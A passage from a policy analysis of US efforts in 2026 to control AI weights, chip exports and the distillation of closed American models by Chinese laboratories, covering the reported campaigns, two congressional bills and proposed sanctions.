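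Large training runs also need hardware that is difficult to hide. CSIS put the cost of about 50,000 H100s at $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, the 29,000 chips needed to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days would cost about $725 million, not including buildings and electricity. Buying that many chips creates orders, contracts and shipping records. By contrast, testing a new fine-tuning method may take one chip, which the researcher may already own.

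### Open weights, theft and smuggling

Control over weights ends when someone publishes them. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours, but Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro from everyone who has downloaded it. The United States could try to stop American companies from publishing weights, though this would raise the free speech questions discussed earlier. It could not stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. Weights are much easier to control than techniques while only one company holds them, but a rival that waits a few months can often download a model that is nearly as good.

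Theft can end control even sooner. The bureau planned to refuse most licenses partly because a single leak would be hard to undo. The thief could send copies anywhere, and the owner might not notice, since the original would still be there. Chip controls would not prevent a thief from using the model, which would need no further training. The weights of the 750-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could fit on nineteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The thief would need far more chips to serve millions of customers, but a spy agency looking for software flaws might need to serve only a few dozen users.

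Chips cannot be copied, but people can smuggle them or buy them through intermediaries. Chinese companies have used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips, according to the bureau. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need a license for advanced chips wherever those companies are located, Hogan Lovells reports. One email can transfer an entire technique, whereas a thousand smuggled chips are only about 3% of the 29,000 needed for the training run above.

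The government may also decide to allow sales. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) ended its presumption against exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began considering qualifying applications case by case. Ten months later, the administration was restricting the rental of similar chips to Chinese companies in Malaysia.

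## Measures against distillation

A laboratory that cannot get a closed model's weights may still be able to train its own model on the closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. In 2026 the US government and the leading American AI companies tried to stop Chinese laboratories from doing this.

### Learning from a stronger model

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described distillation in 2015 as a way to transfer what a large model, the teacher, has learned to a smaller one, the student. The student learns to copy the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word:

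error = −(sum over all words of teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

A teacher's probabilities for the next word contain more information than the word that actually came next. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 70%, "dog" 25% and "car" 5%. Measured against these probabilities, a student that matches them has an error of 0.75, while one that swaps the figures for "dog" and "car" has an error of 1.07. Ordinary training on a sentence that continued with "cat" would give both students the same error, 0.36, because that error depends only on the probability they gave to "cat".

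Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text, but a distiller can still collect millions of answers and fine-tune a model on them. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, distillation gave models new abilities, while reinforcement learning did not.

Distillation is a public method with many lawful uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading laboratories distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's answers, and its license let anyone else train models on those answers too. The American companies object to distillation only when a competitor uses their models without permission.

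### What the companies reported

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
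| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers |

DeepSeek's total is five times the number of written demonstrations that Meta used for its Llama 2 chat models. Some of the requests were also more useful for training than requests for ordinary answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade responses, which provides a reward for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

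The same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that Google also disclosed large-scale attempts to extract its models' abilities.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts and replace each account Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic linked the campaigns to laboratories through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

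These details make the accusations more credible, but they come from Anthropic, which loses business to Chinese rivals and supports tighter chip controls. Outsiders cannot examine the account records. Anthropic also claims that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, but a count of exchanges is not enough to establish this. As Just Security points out, the public record does not show how much any particular laboratory relies on distillation.

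In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude over six weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By those figures, each account averaged about 27 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so Anthropic would have to notice a pattern across thousands of accounts to detect the campaign.

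In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he did not explain how the government knew. Fable had been open to the public for less than four weeks in total because of the June order against Anthropic. If the accusation is right, Fable's answers probably helped in the last stages of Kimi K3's training, after Moonshot had built a strong base model.

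China's commerce ministry rejected American officials' accusations of large-scale distillation as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

### The White House memorandum and two bills

The US government's first formal response was a memorandum that Kratsios sent to federal agencies on April 23, 2026. In it, he accused foreign organizations, mainly in China, of running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. The memorandum imposed no penalties, but Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American companies, help them develop defenses and "explore" ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

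According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios wrote that distilled models lack the full abilities of the originals. But they can appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, and the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5252, define a "model extraction attack" in almost the same words. It means extracting a closed American model's abilities without authorization in order to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve at least one of the following:

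- getting around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- using fraudulent or unauthorized credentials
- breaking terms of service that forbid using the model's answers to train another model

Officials could infer the purpose of requests to a model from their number and pattern, the coordinated use of several accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Training that follows the model owner's terms would not count as an attack.

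The bills differ most in how much choice they leave the government. The House column describes the bill as its sponsors introduced it.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies attackers | State Department, within 180 days | Commerce Department, within 180 days |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on whether to add them | Commerce must add them |
| Freezing their assets | The president may do so | The president must do so |
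| Presidential waiver | Not needed, because sanctions are optional | Allowed if the president certifies to Congress that it is in the national interest |

Both bills would also create a public list of attackers. The House bill would require a vote on the Entity List only for attacks after the first government assessment, so the campaigns reported in February would not trigger a vote. The Senate bill also covers earlier attacks.

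Neither bill makes distillation a crime. The criminal penalties apply to people who willfully violate the sanctions, such as an American banker who moves money for a blocked laboratory. Existing sanctions law sets these penalties at up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 43 to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The U.S. Senate referred S. 5252 to its Banking Committee on August 5 and had recorded no further action by late November. Supporters could still attach one of the bills to the annual defense bill. In July, lawmakers moved to add three other export control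 measures to that bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). All three are apparently about chips or the machines that make them.

### Fraud, permission and the technique itself

The bills avoid several problems that a control on the technique would create. Researchers could still publish papers and code on distillation, so the bills would raise fewer free speech questions. Officials would not have to separate dangerous training scripts from harmless ones, because the same script would be legal or illegal depending on whether the model's owner permitted the distillation. The owner's terms and account records can help show whether it was permitted.

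The third part of the definition is much broader than the campaigns that prompted the bills. Suppose a doctoral student in Toronto pays for an ordinary account, collects 5,000 answers and trains a small model on them for a thesis. If the terms of service forbid this, it would count as a model extraction attack. Both bills cover any foreign person from any country who carries out such an attack. If officials identified the student, the Senate bill would require the president to freeze the student's American assets or issue a waiver. The Senate bill would not cover a student in Boston who did the same thing, because it treats anyone located in the United States as a US person. The House bill, as introduced, does not define the term.

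Officials would be unlikely to pursue a thesis, but the example illustrates an objection in Maldonado (2026), *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a company could change what the law covers by rewriting its terms. Maldonado supports the House bill but wants it to cover only conduct that involves both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. She also wants it to explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and security testing, and to require a public summary of the evidence against each listed company. Otherwise the government might punish a company based mainly on a competitor's accusations.

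The American companies also trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. Johnson notes that critics and several lawsuits accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of building their businesses this way. This makes it harder to argue that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself, though it does not excuse fake accounts.

### Proposals for sanctions

The Just Security article, by an author at the Law Reform Institute, proposes first adding the responsible laboratories to the Entity List, then imposing financial sanctions if the campaigns continue. The author argues that company defenses cannot change the laboratories' incentives, since distillation brings large benefits and costs them little. He prefers optional sanctions because the president can offer to withhold them if a laboratory stops. By that reasoning, the mandatory sanctions in the later Senate bill would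 weaken the government's bargaining position, although the bill's waiver would restore some of it.

Sanctions would also burden American businesses. Cloud providers would have to check whether their customers had ties to a listed laboratory, perhaps through a subsidiary or reseller. Freezing a laboratory's assets could disrupt payments, hosting and licenses, including those of American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. The paper treats these concerns as legitimate and recommends transition periods and general licenses to limit the disruption.

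A cheaper measure would be to help American companies warn each other about fake accounts. They already share some information, but uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, has limited this sharing. The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that narrow exchanges about security are legal, as the two agencies did for cybersecurity in 2014.

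Other proposals connect distillation with chip controls. The Washington advocacy group FDD Action (2026) describes distillation as a loophole in the chip controls, because China can distill closed American models instead of training its own. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for government policy to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires these chips, so limits on them also limit distillation.

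Anthropic's argument is weaker for the simplest kind of distillation. Suppose each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, and that MiniMax used them to fine-tune a model with 750 billion parameters. By the formula used earlier for fine-tuning, that would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data center may still rent about 760 chips to Chinese companies without a license, and those chips could do the fine-tuning in about four and a half days. Reinforcement learning on tasks written by Claude would take far longer, because the model being trained would have to generate many attempts at each task.

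### Z.ai's late model

Reuters reported on November 26, 2026, that defenses against distillation had slowed Chinese developers. In The Business Times' version, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), two unnamed people said that the Chinese company Z.ai had planned to release its next main model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind. One of them said that better safeguards at American companies were partly responsible. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new limits on rented chips could delay the release until early 2027 or later. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

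*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters the safeguards had slowed the company's work too. That makes the claim more credible than if it concerned only one company. Many other outlets repeated the story without adding independent evidence. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), for example, notes that all the information comes from insiders.

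The chip rule took effect only on November 19, and the source mentioned it as a possible cause of further delay, so it is unlikely to explain why Z.ai was already late. But Chinese companies had faced other chip limits for years, and data centers may have turned customers away before the deadline. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's November release, GLM-5.4, and training a model that much larger could easily run late for ordinary technical reasons. The insiders may also have preferred to blame American companies rather than their own engineers.

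The safeguards therefore probably caused some delay, but nobody outside Z.ai can tell how much. A release at the end of December would have been one or two months late, and the safeguards were only part of the reason. The gap between open and closed models had not clearly widened by early December. Raschka's December estimate of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was close to the average that Epoch AI had found before the reported slowdown. But Raschka used a different measure, and Moonshot may have collected much of that model's training data before the safeguards improved.

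Even if the safeguards caused most of the delay, they did not control the technique. Z.ai's engineers still knew how to distill a model, but had more trouble getting answers from a strong one. Those answers are an input, like chips, and a few companies control the supply. This fits Constantin's account of Moonshot, which began distilling models from Google and Meta when those from OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to copy.

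Every company with a sufficiently strong model would need effective defenses to keep good answers from a determined laboratory. Those defenses also affect ordinary customers. Anthropic tightened its checks on students, security researchers and startups because distillers had often posed as them. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This may be difficult, because a clear explanation helps both a reader and a model trained on it.

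### Copies of copies

Moonshot publishes the weights of its main models. If Kimi K3 learned from Fable, any laboratory that downloads Kimi K3 can use it to teach its own model some of the same skills without using Claude. The laboratory can also get more information from each answer than Moonshot could from Fable's, because it can run Kimi K3 on its own chips and see the probabilities for every word. However, Kimi K3 is a weaker teacher than Fable.

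The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, a Taiwanese think tank, argues in an analysis cited by Just Security that abilities a few Chinese laboratories took through distillation are already spreading to others through published designs and open weights. It is hard to measure how much of the laboratories' progress comes from American models, since they also make their own improvements. In April, two House committees announced an investigation into both the distillation and the release of the resulting models for anyone to download.

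The two bills would do little about this later spread. They cover extraction only from closed American models, so a laboratory that trained on Kimi K3's answers would not be committing a model extraction attack, even if some of Kimi K3's skills came from Fable. The government could put Moonshot on the Entity List and freeze its American assets, but this would not affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded.
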